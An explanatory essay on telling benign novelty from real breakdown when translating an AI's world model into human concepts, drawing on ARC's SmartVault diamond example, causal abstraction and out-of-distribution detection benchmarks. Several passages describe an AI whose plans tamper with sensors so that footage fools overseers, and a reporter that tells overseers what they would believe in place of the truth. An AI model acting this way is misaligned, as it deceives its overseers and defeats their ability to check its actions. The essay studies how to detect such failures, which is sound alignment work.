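# Telling Harmless Novelty from a Real Breakdown in the Match Between Human and AI Concepts

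## What it means for a human concept to carry over into an AI's model

People who oversee an AI system usually think about the world in coarser terms than the system's model uses. For example, an overseer may want to know whether a diamond is still in its vault, while an AI that predicts the physical world in detail may represent the position of every object in the building, along with quantities for which people have no words. A *concept correspondence* is a rule that translates each state of the AI's model into a value of the human concept, such as "in the vault" or "gone". If the rule is correct, an overseer can use the AI's predictions without understanding how the AI arrives at them.

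Every such translation has a *validity region*, the set of situations in which it gives correct answers. Nobody can list all of these situations in advance. New situations keep arising, and most are harmless. An overseer therefore has to distinguish *benign novelty*, a new situation in which the translation still holds, from *breakdown*, a situation in which it gives a wrong answer or no definite answer.

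### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the actuators using a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look equally good in both cases.

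The overseer wants to know whether the diamond is really there. The predictor plausibly contains this information, since it could hardly forecast accurately what a blocked camera will show without it. Christiano and colleagues propose a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions about them. In their example of a good reporter, the predictor has a variable for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. The human has a single variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter searches the positions for the diamond and returns the human value that covers its coordinates.

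ARC calls this reporter the *direct translator*. The alternative, the *human simulator*, reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answer on every training example that people judge correctly, so the training score can't distinguish them. They give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the overseer needs help. ARC therefore describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

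### When a translation holds

Work on causal abstraction, the study of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one, supplies an exact definition. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix their values. An intervention sets some variables by hand and lets the equations settle the rest. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, relate two such models through a map from the states of one to the states of the other. Write L for the detailed model, H for the human's model and t for the map. Let u be the background conditions and a an intervention, for instance a sequence of vault actions, and let u′ and a′ be the same conditions and intervention redescribed in human terms. The translation holds for the situation (u, a) when

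t(L(u, a)) = H(u′, a′).

The left side of the equation is the result of running the detailed model and then translating the outcome, and the right side is the result of translating first and then running the human's model. Beckers and Halpern count H as an abstraction of L only if the two results are equal for all background conditions and all *allowed* interventions. The validity region is the set of situations in which the equation is true.

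Whether the abstraction holds depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe an object above the ground, with velocity, height and mass in the detailed model and only kinetic and potential energy in the coarse one. Changing the mass alone changes both energies, but it corresponds to no intervention on the coarse model, which therefore predicts no change, and the equation fails. The abstraction holds if one disallows changes to the mass alone and keeps the interventions that set all three quantities together.

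Exact agreement is also rare in practice. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure the distance between the outcomes of the two routes and accept the coarse model if the worst case stays within a tolerance α. Their running example is El Niño, a description that reduces wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of the equatorial Pacific to a few states and predicts them only roughly. They add that the worst case is often too strict a test. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average is 70°F. One of their definitions therefore weights each detailed intervention by how likely it is.

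That repair works better for thermostats than for vaults, because an AI that searches for plans with good-looking footage may find sensor tampering even if tampering is very unlikely among plans drawn at random. Another weakness is that Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the distance and give zero weight to any variable of no interest, so the definition includes a judgement about what matters before anyone has run a test.

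Researchers use *interchange interventions* to estimate how well a neural network agrees with a coarse model. They take internal values that the network computes on one input, insert them while it processes another, and check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. The share of trials that agree is a graded measure of faithfulness (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and held only their sum by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative description fitted only some of the time, which they took as a sign that the network represents different quantities for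 different inputs. When they matched descriptions to inputs, the descriptions became less faithful as they had to cover more inputs.

A high score counts as evidence only if there is some limit on how complicated t can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, under fairly weak assumptions, some t will match any network to any algorithm. They tested language models with random weights on the task of picking out the indirect object of a sentence, and reached 100% agreement. These models had learned nothing, so the agreement came from t. A sufficiently complicated t could likewise extract "in the vault" from a predictor that had no representation of diamonds. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit on t's complexity.

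### A drill, a covered lens and a copy

Suppose the human's model of the vault has three yes-or-no variables: T (a thief gets away with the stone), D (the diamond is in the vault) and C (the camera shows a diamond). Its equations are D = not T and C = D. The redescribed situation supplies the value of T.

Now a robber arrives with a new kind of drill, and the AI stops him with an equally new countermeasure. The detailed model simulates metal, heat and motion unlike anything in its training data and ends with the diamond on its pedestal, so t returns D = yes and C = yes. In human terms, no thief succeeded, so T = no, and H also gives D = yes and C = yes. The *mechanism*, the causal route to the result, is new, but the human's model has no variables detailed enough to represent what is new about it. In an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, the podcaster Daniel Filan gives an extreme example in which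 an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls must one day beat the devil at chess to protect it. If it wins, the diamond is in the vault in the same sense as before.

Next, a thief takes the diamond and hangs a picture of it in front of the lens. Running the detailed model and then applying t gives D = no and C = yes. The human's model, with T = yes, gives D = no and C = no, because in that model thefts show up on camera, so the two routes give different values for C. The overseer sees only C = yes, not T or D, and reasons backwards through C = D to conclude that the diamond is safe. A human simulator returns the same wrong answer. A direct translator would return "gone", but the two have identical training records, so the overseer cannot tell which one is installed.

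One could repair the human's model by adding an intervention, "cover the lens", which sets C to yes regardless of D. Both routes then give D = no and C = yes, so the equation holds again. Whether a situation is a breakdown thus depends on which interventions the human's model includes. Adding interventions one at a time will not cover every case. Christiano and colleagues give an open-ended list of ways footage can look normal when the scene is not, including failed photodetectors and data that never came from the camera.

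Finally, a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom. The detailed model ends with the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement. For D, t should return yes if "the diamond" means a stone of exactly this kind, and no if it means that particular stone. The two readings had always given the same answer before, so nobody had needed to choose between them. Without a value for t, there is no fact about whether the two routes agree, so the case is a breakdown of the "no definite answer" sort.

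Some will find this too hasty. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats the replica as a clear departure because the picture no longer looks stable for the usual reason, which is that the atoms stayed put. Christiano and colleagues say something similar about a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one. People could disagree about when a chair is "the same", but it is plainly false that nothing has happened to this one. Christiano and colleagues limit their project to questions that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood the situation. An overseer can often do the same by asking whether anyone has moved the stone. That question has a definite answer, but someone still has to decide whether the answer settles what people cared about.

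### Where false alarms come from

A novelty detector flags whatever is unlike its reference data. Whether the translation holds is a separate matter, so there are four combinations.

| | Translation holds | Translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks familiar** | An ordinary night with no robbery. No flag, correctly. | The camera replays last night's footage during a theft. No flag: a missed breakdown. |
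| **Looks unfamiliar** | The AI stops a robber with a new drill. Flag: a false alarm. | A thief covers the lens with a picture that flickers oddly. Flag, correctly. |

All the false alarms of an ideal novelty detector come from the lower left cell, and all its misses come from the upper right. Making the detector more sensitive to novelty increases the false alarms but doesn't reduce the misses, because the replayed footage is footage of an ordinary night. Xu gives an example of a false alarm in the interview with Filan. If every training example dates from before 2023, a detector that flags any value absent from the training data will flag the date as soon as someone uses the system in 2024.

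Whether something seems familiar depends on whether the detector is applied to the input or to the model's computation. Replayed footage is ordinary video, but the predictor may use a very unusual computation to forecast it. ARC notes more generally that a model may process an innocuous input abnormally and an outlier normally.

### Covariate, semantic and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers describe changed conditions with probabilities. Let x be an input and y its right label, let P be the distribution of the reference data and Q the distribution the system meets later. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a Q that differs from P. The difference can take several forms:

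- *Covariate shift*: Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). The inputs change and the right label for each input stays the same.
- *Semantic shift*: Q(y ∉ K) > 0, where K is the set of known classes and P(y ∈ K) = 1. Some inputs belong to none of the known classes.
- *Concept shift*: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for some x. The right label for the same input changes.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a change from handwritten to typed characters as an example of covariate shift. Their example of semantic shift is a photograph of an airplane given to a model that sorts cats from dogs.

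How a case is classified depends on how much information the detector receives. Suppose x is the vault's footage and y is the answer to "is the diamond there?". The new drill is then a covariate shift. The atomic copy resembles a semantic shift, since neither known answer clearly applies. Replayed footage is a concept shift, because frames that used to go with "yes" now go with "no". No detector that receives only x can catch it, since identical inputs get identical scores. If x is instead the complete detailed state of the building, the same theft is a covariate shift, because the diamond's location follows from that state as before.

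Covariate shift does not guarantee safety either. The correct label for each input stays the same, but a reporter can still return the wrong one for an input unlike any in its training data.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors give each case a score for how suspicious it is, and the user picks a threshold above which the detector flags a case. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real breakdowns that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

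Suppose a detector scores eight nights at the vault. Three are breakdowns, with scores of 9, 7 and 3, and five are harmless, with scores of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The harmless night that scored 8 is the night of the new drill, and the breakdown that scored 3 is the night of the replayed footage. With the threshold at 6, the detector catches two of the three breakdowns (a true-positive rate of 67%) and flags one of the five harmless nights (a false-positive rate of 20%). To catch the remaining breakdown, the threshold has to be below 3. At 2.5, the detector catches all three breakdowns but also flags three of the five harmless nights.

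*AUROC* sums up the detector in a single number. It is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a random breakdown scores higher than a random harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The three breakdowns and five harmless nights form 15 pairs. The breakdown at 9 outscores all five harmless nights, the one at 7 outscores four and the one at 3 outscores two, so the AUROC is 11/15, or about 0.73.

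Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the detector could barely distinguish dogs from the classes in the training set.

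### Four ways to draw the line

There are four main views on how to tell harmless novelty from a breakdown. On the first, novelty is harmless as long as the right answer for each input stays the same, and a breakdown begins where that answer changes or no known answer fits. The second counts only *harmful shift* as a breakdown, meaning a change in the data that lowers a model's accuracy by more than a set tolerance. The third, which underlies *mechanistic anomaly detection*, flags a case when the model's output arises for an unusual internal reason, whether or not the input looks unusual. The fourth, a sceptical view, is that the line can't be drawn without value judgments. In a new setting, the features that usually mark a concept may no longer occur together, which some writers call model splintering, and only what people care about can then settle which of those features the concept should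 follow.

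## Judging a new case by whether its label changes

Most research on out-of-distribution detection concerns image classifiers, and much of it assumes that novelty matters only when it changes the label. On this view, a detector should flag semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift.

One argument for this view is that a classifier can only be wrong about an animal from none of its classes, but may well be right about a sketch of a cat. People train classifiers to handle cases beyond the training examples, and a detector that flags the sketch discards a potentially correct answer and takes up reviewers' time. The rule is also practical, because whether a picture shows a known kind of object depends only on the picture and the list of classes. Researchers can therefore settle it once and test every model on the same images. In the vault example, the rule passes the new drill and flags the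 atomic copy.

### Full-spectrum detection

Early benchmarks didn't reward detectors for tolerating new styles. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticized these benchmarks for either leaving out known classes with a new appearance or counting them as out-of-distribution. Counting them as out-of-distribution contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data. If they are left out, a detector can do well by using contrast and texture alone, for example when the known images are all white handwritten digits on black and the new ones are textures or landscapes.

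Yang, Zhou and Liu built such a detector. It uses the average and spread of activity in each channel of a network's first layer, which depend on an image's style and very little on what it depicts. On the classic test with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its AUROC averaged above 0.997, higher than that of any established detector in their comparison.

Their *full-spectrum* design adds known classes with a new appearance to the test and requires the detector to accept them. It also separates new classes that look similar to the training images (*near*) from ones that look very different (*far*). In the digits benchmark, street photographs of house numbers count as known, while letters and clothes on an MNIST-like background count as new. A second benchmark does the same with photographs of animals and vehicles. In the third, which imitates a hospital setting, a classifier learns to recognize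 COVID-19 from chest X-rays in one Spanish image bank. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as known, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as new.

### Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores

The way the usual detectors compute suspicion helps explain what went wrong in these tests. A classifier turns an image into a list of internal *features*, then uses them to compute one number for each class, the class's *logit*. The model's answer is the class with the highest logit. Here f₁, …, f_K are the logits of the K known classes.

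The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as suspicious. Suppose an image gets logits of 8 for cat, 2 for airplane and 1 for truck. The probability of cat is then 0.997, and the detector passes the image. An image with logits of 4, −2 and −3 also gets 0.997, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

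The *energy* score takes their overall size into account:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

A higher energy is more suspicious because familiar objects tend to produce large logits, and so low energies. The first image has an energy of about −8.0 and the second about −4.0, so the second looks more suspicious even though the model's confidence is the same for both.

*Mahalanobis distance* skips the logits and works with the features. For each known class c, one computes the average feature vector μ_c of its training images, along with a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary within classes. The score of an image with features z is its distance to the nearest class average:

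d = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a variance of 4 and the other 0.25. An image 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

### When known objects change their appearance

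On the classic MNIST test, these three scores had an average AUROC of at least 0.95 for near classes. Once the known digits included house numbers and postal digits, MSP fell to 0.36, energy to 0.32 and Mahalanobis distance to 0.70. A value below 0.5 means the detector ranks a pair wrongly more often than not, so MSP and energy usually rated a photographed "7" as less familiar than a letter or a shoe in the style of the training images. On the X-rays, MSP fell to 0.22, so it tended to rate a bone scan as more familiar than a chest X-ray from another hospital.

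Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed to subtract the style. If an image's features consist of a part that depends on the object and a part that depends on the style, and the two are independent, then the log-probability of the object part is

log p(object) = log p(all features) − log p(style).

They estimate the first term on the right from the network's last layer and the second from the first-layer statistics that had solved the classic test. The resulting score, SEM, raised the AUROC for near classes to 0.88 on digits and 0.97 on X-rays. On photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the best older method.

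SEM loses useful information by discarding style. On the classic MNIST test, where style alone identifies the new classes, it did worse than the scores it was meant to replace. On the hospital benchmark, its AUROC for telling chest X-rays from small photographs of animals and vehicles was 0.53, little better than guessing, which makes the independence assumption less convincing.

### ImageNet-OOD

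The full-spectrum benchmarks still took their new classes from other image collections, so a new object usually came with a new style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to vary only the object. Their known classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, the collection most image classifiers are trained on, and their new classes came from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. The same people gathered both collections in the same way, so the photographs look alike.

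Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky put most of their work into making sure that the new classes were really new. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. They removed every known class and everything above or below it in the tree, since a picture of a "frozen dessert" may well show "ice cream", a known class. They removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories and doesn't record, for example, that cattle are herbivores. They also removed classes that a classifier could reasonably place under a broader known category, as when one trained on dogs and vehicles is shown a cat. Some remaining pairs had different names but indistinguishable pictures, such as violas and violins, or aqualungs and the scuba divers who wear them. The team spent 20 hours choosing 637 clearly distinct classes by hand and another 6 hours removing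 mislabelled pictures, which left 31,807 images.

They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, the largest logit (Max-Logit), a measure of the angle between vectors (Max-Cosine), the distance to the nearest training images (KNN), a mixture of features and logits (ViM), and two methods that modify the features first (ASH-B and ReAct). The table gives the average AUROC. In the first two columns of numbers, the detector should flag new objects and pass known ones. In the last column, it should flag every image that the classifier gets wrong.

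| Detector | New objects against ordinary photographs of known ones | New objects against sketches of known ones | Wrong answers against right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.848 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| KNN | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |
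| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.369 | 0.657 |

Years of work on detectors had barely improved their ability to spot new objects. On ImageNet-OOD, no method beat MSP by as much as 0.01, although ASH-B had led MSP by more than 0.05 on an older, less carefully controlled test set. With sketches as the known images, every detector fell below 0.5, and the newer ones fell further than MSP. They reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a change of object.

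Sketches might be further from ordinary photographs than the new objects are. To check this, the team used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest neighbor in ImageNet-1K, then compared new objects with restyled known objects at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still flagged the restyled objects more readily.

For example, the classifier recognized one photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the new objects. When the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence. The photograph still ranked as more familiar than 95% of the new objects by MSP, but the figure dropped to 84% by energy and about 61% by ViM and ReAct. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the new objects would therefore have flagged the zoomed photograph too, although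 neither its label nor the classifier's prediction had changed.

A single photograph is weak evidence, but a test with untrained networks supports the same conclusion. A network with random weights has learned no classes, so detectors that use it should have no basis for rating one image as more familiar than another. They still rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while scoring close to chance on the ImageNet-OOD images. So part of the detectors' response to style must come from the network's structure and the statistics of the image.

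The last column of the table gives results for a rival goal, *failure detection*, which counts any misclassified image as a case to flag, whether its class is new or known. MSP was the best method in every failure-detection comparison. Max-Logit is slightly better than MSP at finding new classes but clearly worse at finding errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced this difference to known objects that the classifier gets wrong. Both methods rank new objects almost identically, but Max-Logit ranks the misclassified known objects as more familiar than MSP does. That is an improvement under the label view, which says known objects should pass, but a drawback for someone who relies on the classifier's answers and needs its errors flagged.

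### Why a classifier's features may not be enough

Li and colleagues argue that a better score won't fix this, because a classifier's features and logits serve a different purpose. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's features are, and MSP measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

Suppose a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs receives an airplane. The airplane looks like neither, but it may have some feature that the classifier uses to separate the two. Because the probabilities for cat and dog must add up to 1, the classifier can then label the airplane "dog" with high confidence. The corresponding problem in feature space occurred in the network that Li and colleagues trained without dogs, where dogs overlapped with cats. The vault's reporter is in a similar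 position, because training on ordinary nights with and without a diamond does not require it to develop features that separate a diamond from a photograph of one.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the failure is due to the features and how much to the score. They took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and gave a simple linear classifier labelled examples of both the known images and the new ones, which no real detector has. They called this classifier an *oracle* and treated its performance on held-out images as the best that any method could achieve with those features. On harder sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The remaining error shrinks only slowly as networks grow, and it was still above 5% with the largest they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

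Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle. Much of the difference came from irrelevant features, which add to the distance between images without separating known from new. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed the new images to find those directions, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the right directions.

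Scores based on uncertainty have a separate problem, which is that familiar images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects at once, and a model is rightly unsure which one to name. The AUROC for separating these from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. New images can also leave a model quite sure of itself. Across 14 networks, detectors based on logits missed more than 60% of new images on average at the threshold that passes 95% of known ones. (Papers in this field often count known images as the "positive" cases, so they call this miss rate a false-positive rate.)

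In one of their examples, they trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then gave it sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI. The detectors failed to flag more than 95% of these pairs. This result is less damaging than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels and, on the label view, the detectors were right to let the pairs through.

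Li and colleagues also tried some obvious fixes. They added an "anything else" class, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples, to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. This worked for bottles and cans but failed for hamsters and mice. Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution, did not help reliably. Fitting the known images better sometimes made the models worse at detecting new ones, because an image's probability among known cases doesn't determine its probability among new ones.

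### The price of training on outliers

Another repair is *outlier exposure*, which shows the model examples of other classes during training and rewards it for being unsure about them. The training loss becomes

(error on known classes) + λ × (distance from an even spread of probabilities on outliers),

where λ sets how much weight the outliers get. This usually makes new classes much easier to detect. It can also make the model worse at recognizing known ones under new conditions. When Li and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%.

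Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found the same trade-off in several leading methods. Without outlier training, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 87% of known-class images with added noise, and MSP missed 42% of new-class images at the 95% threshold. POEM, one of the leading methods, reduced the misses to 3%, but accuracy on noisy images fell to 79%. They also varied λ in a method that trains for high uncertainty on outliers. As λ rose from 0 to 0.5, misses fell from 35% to 6%, but the error rate on noisy images rose from 10% to 19%.

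They also proved a bound that accounts for the conflict. Let G be the model's error (its cross-entropy loss) on known classes under covariate shift, K the number of classes, and R the loss that measures how far its predictions for new classes are from an even spread. R is smallest, at log K, when the predictions are perfectly even. Let d measure how differently models of this kind can behave on new classes and on covariate-shifted known ones. Then

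G ≥ C − √2 · √(R − log K) − 2d,

where C is a constant that depends on the data and the family of models. Successful outlier training reduces R towards log K, so the middle term vanishes and the lowest possible error goes up. The intuition is that a model which has learned to be unsure about unfamiliar objects will be unsure about snow-covered familiar ones too, provided that it treats the two alike. If d is large, the bound is too low to matter. Zhang and colleagues reply that new classes are so varied that some will always resemble known ones.

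Their remedy separates two kinds of uncertainty. The model produces a probability distribution over possible class probabilities, which can express both a best guess and how certain that guess is. For three classes, the parameters (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give an average prediction of 80%, 10% and 10%, but the first distribution is much more spread out. *Decoupled uncertainty learning* takes a trained classifier and increases this spread on outliers, while a second term in the loss keeps the average prediction, and so the classifier's confidence, unchanged. The detector uses the spread to identify outliers. On CIFAR-10, this method missed 6% of new-class images and kept accuracy on noisy images at 88%.

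The conflict therefore seems to come from how people have trained these models, and much of it is avoidable. It was also far milder on larger photographs. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, none of the older methods lost more than about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy under noise, though they detected little more than the baseline did. The remedy still missed 49% of new-class images there, compared with 58% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues also measured detection against clean images of known classes. A detector may still flag a noisy ship that the classifier labels correctly, and the full-spectrum tests were designed to expose that kind of false alarm.

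More generally, Li and colleagues argue that because designers build networks to keep their predictions the same when style changes, it makes little sense to use those predictions to detect such changes. They advise deciding first whether a given change calls for a correct answer or an alarm.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The original full-spectrum benchmarks were small and went missing from their official repository, according to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Researchers moved to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which applies the same design to ImageNet and counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known objects as known. Many have also moved from ordinary classifiers to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can take any list of class names and pick the one that best matches a picture.

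In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors. They split ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, separating closely related classes, so that dalmatians were known and Great Pyrenees were new. They then added restyled and corrupted pictures of both groups so that detectors couldn't use style as a clue. All nine detectors' scores fell, by 0.04 to 0.07. The best detector, NegPrompt, fell from 0.81 to 0.75. These drops are much smaller than the collapses of 2022, but the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

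On satellite pictures from different years, where the classes are kinds of buildings and land use, no detector scored above 0.57. CLIP identified the known classes correctly only 20% to 40% of the time, so it may have been too weak on this subject for any detector to work.

Several later methods are designed to handle changes of style. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) average the predictions of an ordinary classifier, CLIP and a small classifier trained on CLIP's features, and report greater robustness than ordinary or CLIP-based classifiers have alone. *ΔEnergy* (2025) tunes CLIP and tests whether the tuned model can separate restyled known classes from new ones. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a new score improved several CLIP detectors under covariate shift. Training on more examples did not always help, since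 one of these detectors missed more new classes after training on four examples per class than after training on one.

The largest recent gain comes from adapting the detector while it is in use. The method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) estimates which images in the first test batch are new and tracks the direction in feature space that separates them from the known ones. With CLIP, its AUROC was 0.12 higher than the best earlier detector's, averaged over 15 kinds of severe corruption, and 0.03 higher on clean images. The gain fits Li and colleagues' finding that the useful directions depend on the particular novelty, since the method looks for those directions in the test data.

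Gains from detectors fitted to examples of new classes need more caution. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared detectors fitted and tested on different images from the same outside collection with detectors tested on a collection not used for fitting. For a linear detector on ImageNet features, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of a score that uses no outside examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognize a particular collection. The same effect probably inflates the result of Li and colleagues' oracle, which was trained and tested on images from one collection, so the practical limit may be lower than theirs. Lee and Kang did find it harmless to tune a single constant on a collection set aside for that purpose.

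Detection of new classes in familiar styles has improved considerably, at least on the older tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 on ImageNet-OOD with EVA02-L, a large modern network, compared with a best average of 0.81 in 2023. Some of this gain may be illusory, because EVA02-L had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's supposedly new classes.

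Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a known class. Trained annotators examined each of these using an AI-written description and a reverse image search, and found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One was a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had listed as an electric ray. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the best ordinary classifier failed to flag 64% of the 655 as new. CLIP-type models did better when a language model listed close relatives of each known class as alternatives, but the best of them still missed 51%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the new objects, the best model missed only 6%, which shows that its features were good enough to separate the images once it had the right alternatives.

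These images are unusually hard, since each had already misled a human annotator. The rule "flag new classes" could not be applied to 980 of the 2,597 candidates, more than a third, because the annotators could not settle on a label for them. The known images all came from the ordinary validation set, so the test does not show how many restyled known objects the same detectors would flag.

A detector that met the full-spectrum standard perfectly would still miss some dangerous cases. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a model judged whether recordings of brain activity were normal, and its performance fell almost to chance on perturbed recordings. MSP barely distinguished these from ordinary recordings, while a generative method distinguished them well, although such methods have a poor record on images. The perturbations changed the signal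 but not the correct diagnosis, so by the label view they were covariate shift and a detector should not have flagged them.

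## Judging a new case by whether it causes errors

On the view that only harmful shift counts, a detector should raise an alarm when the model gives wrong answers, whatever the cause, but not merely because the situation is strange. It should therefore flag the perturbed brain recordings, because they made the model's answers nearly worthless.

### Errors on one case and errors on average

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define the cases to flag relative to a particular model. A detector should reject inputs that the deployed model would misclassify and accept those it would classify correctly. This is the goal of failure detection, at which MSP did best on ImageNet-OOD. New classes still count as failures, but a sketch of a cat may be harmless for a strong classifier and a failure for a weak one, so no single list of cases to flag works for every model.

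In use, nobody knows whether a single answer is wrong without checking it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore test the average. Let R(P) be the model's average loss on the reference data, for instance its error rate, and R(Q) its average loss in use. A shift is harmful when

R(Q) > R(P) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. The test computes an upper bound on R(P) from held-out data and a lower bound on R(Q) that it updates as labelled cases arrive. It raises an alarm once the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε. Suppose the reference error is at most 7% and the tolerance is 5 points. An observed error of 15% is not enough after 50 cases, because the lower bound is still far below 12%, but it becomes enough as evidence accumulates. The lower bound is built to hold at all times at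 once, so the user can check after every case without pushing the chance of a false alarm above the chosen level.

This test does not flag the new drill in the vault, since the answer "the diamond is there" stays correct. But the test needs true labels for the cases that come up in use, and these may arrive late or never. It also averages over cases, so one undetected theft in a thousand nights raises the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which is below any tolerance a user is likely to choose. That increase is acceptable for a bank predicting loan defaults, but not for the owner of a diamond, who can lose it through a single error.

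### Asking only where the surviving rules differ

Without labels, a monitor needs some other sign that the model may be wrong. One candidate is disagreement among rules that fit all the past data equally well. If these rules all give the same answer to a new case, the past data determine that answer, however strange the case looks. Otherwise, more than one answer is consistent with the data.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned this into a learning framework in *Knows What It Knows*. Their enumeration algorithm starts with a finite set of candidate rules, one of which must be correct. For each input, it computes the answer of every remaining rule. If the answers agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the true label and deletes every rule that got the case wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so an algorithm that starts with n rules can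 output it at most n − 1 times.

Suppose there are four candidate rules for when the diamond is in the vault: the camera shows it, the scale under the pedestal reads the full weight, both of these hold, or the door has stayed shut.

| Night | Camera rule | Scale rule | Camera-and-scale rule | Door rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guard opens the door to clean | yes | yes | yes | no | "I don't know". The label is "yes", so the door rule goes. |
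| The AI stops a robber with a new drill | yes | yes | yes | deleted | "Yes" |
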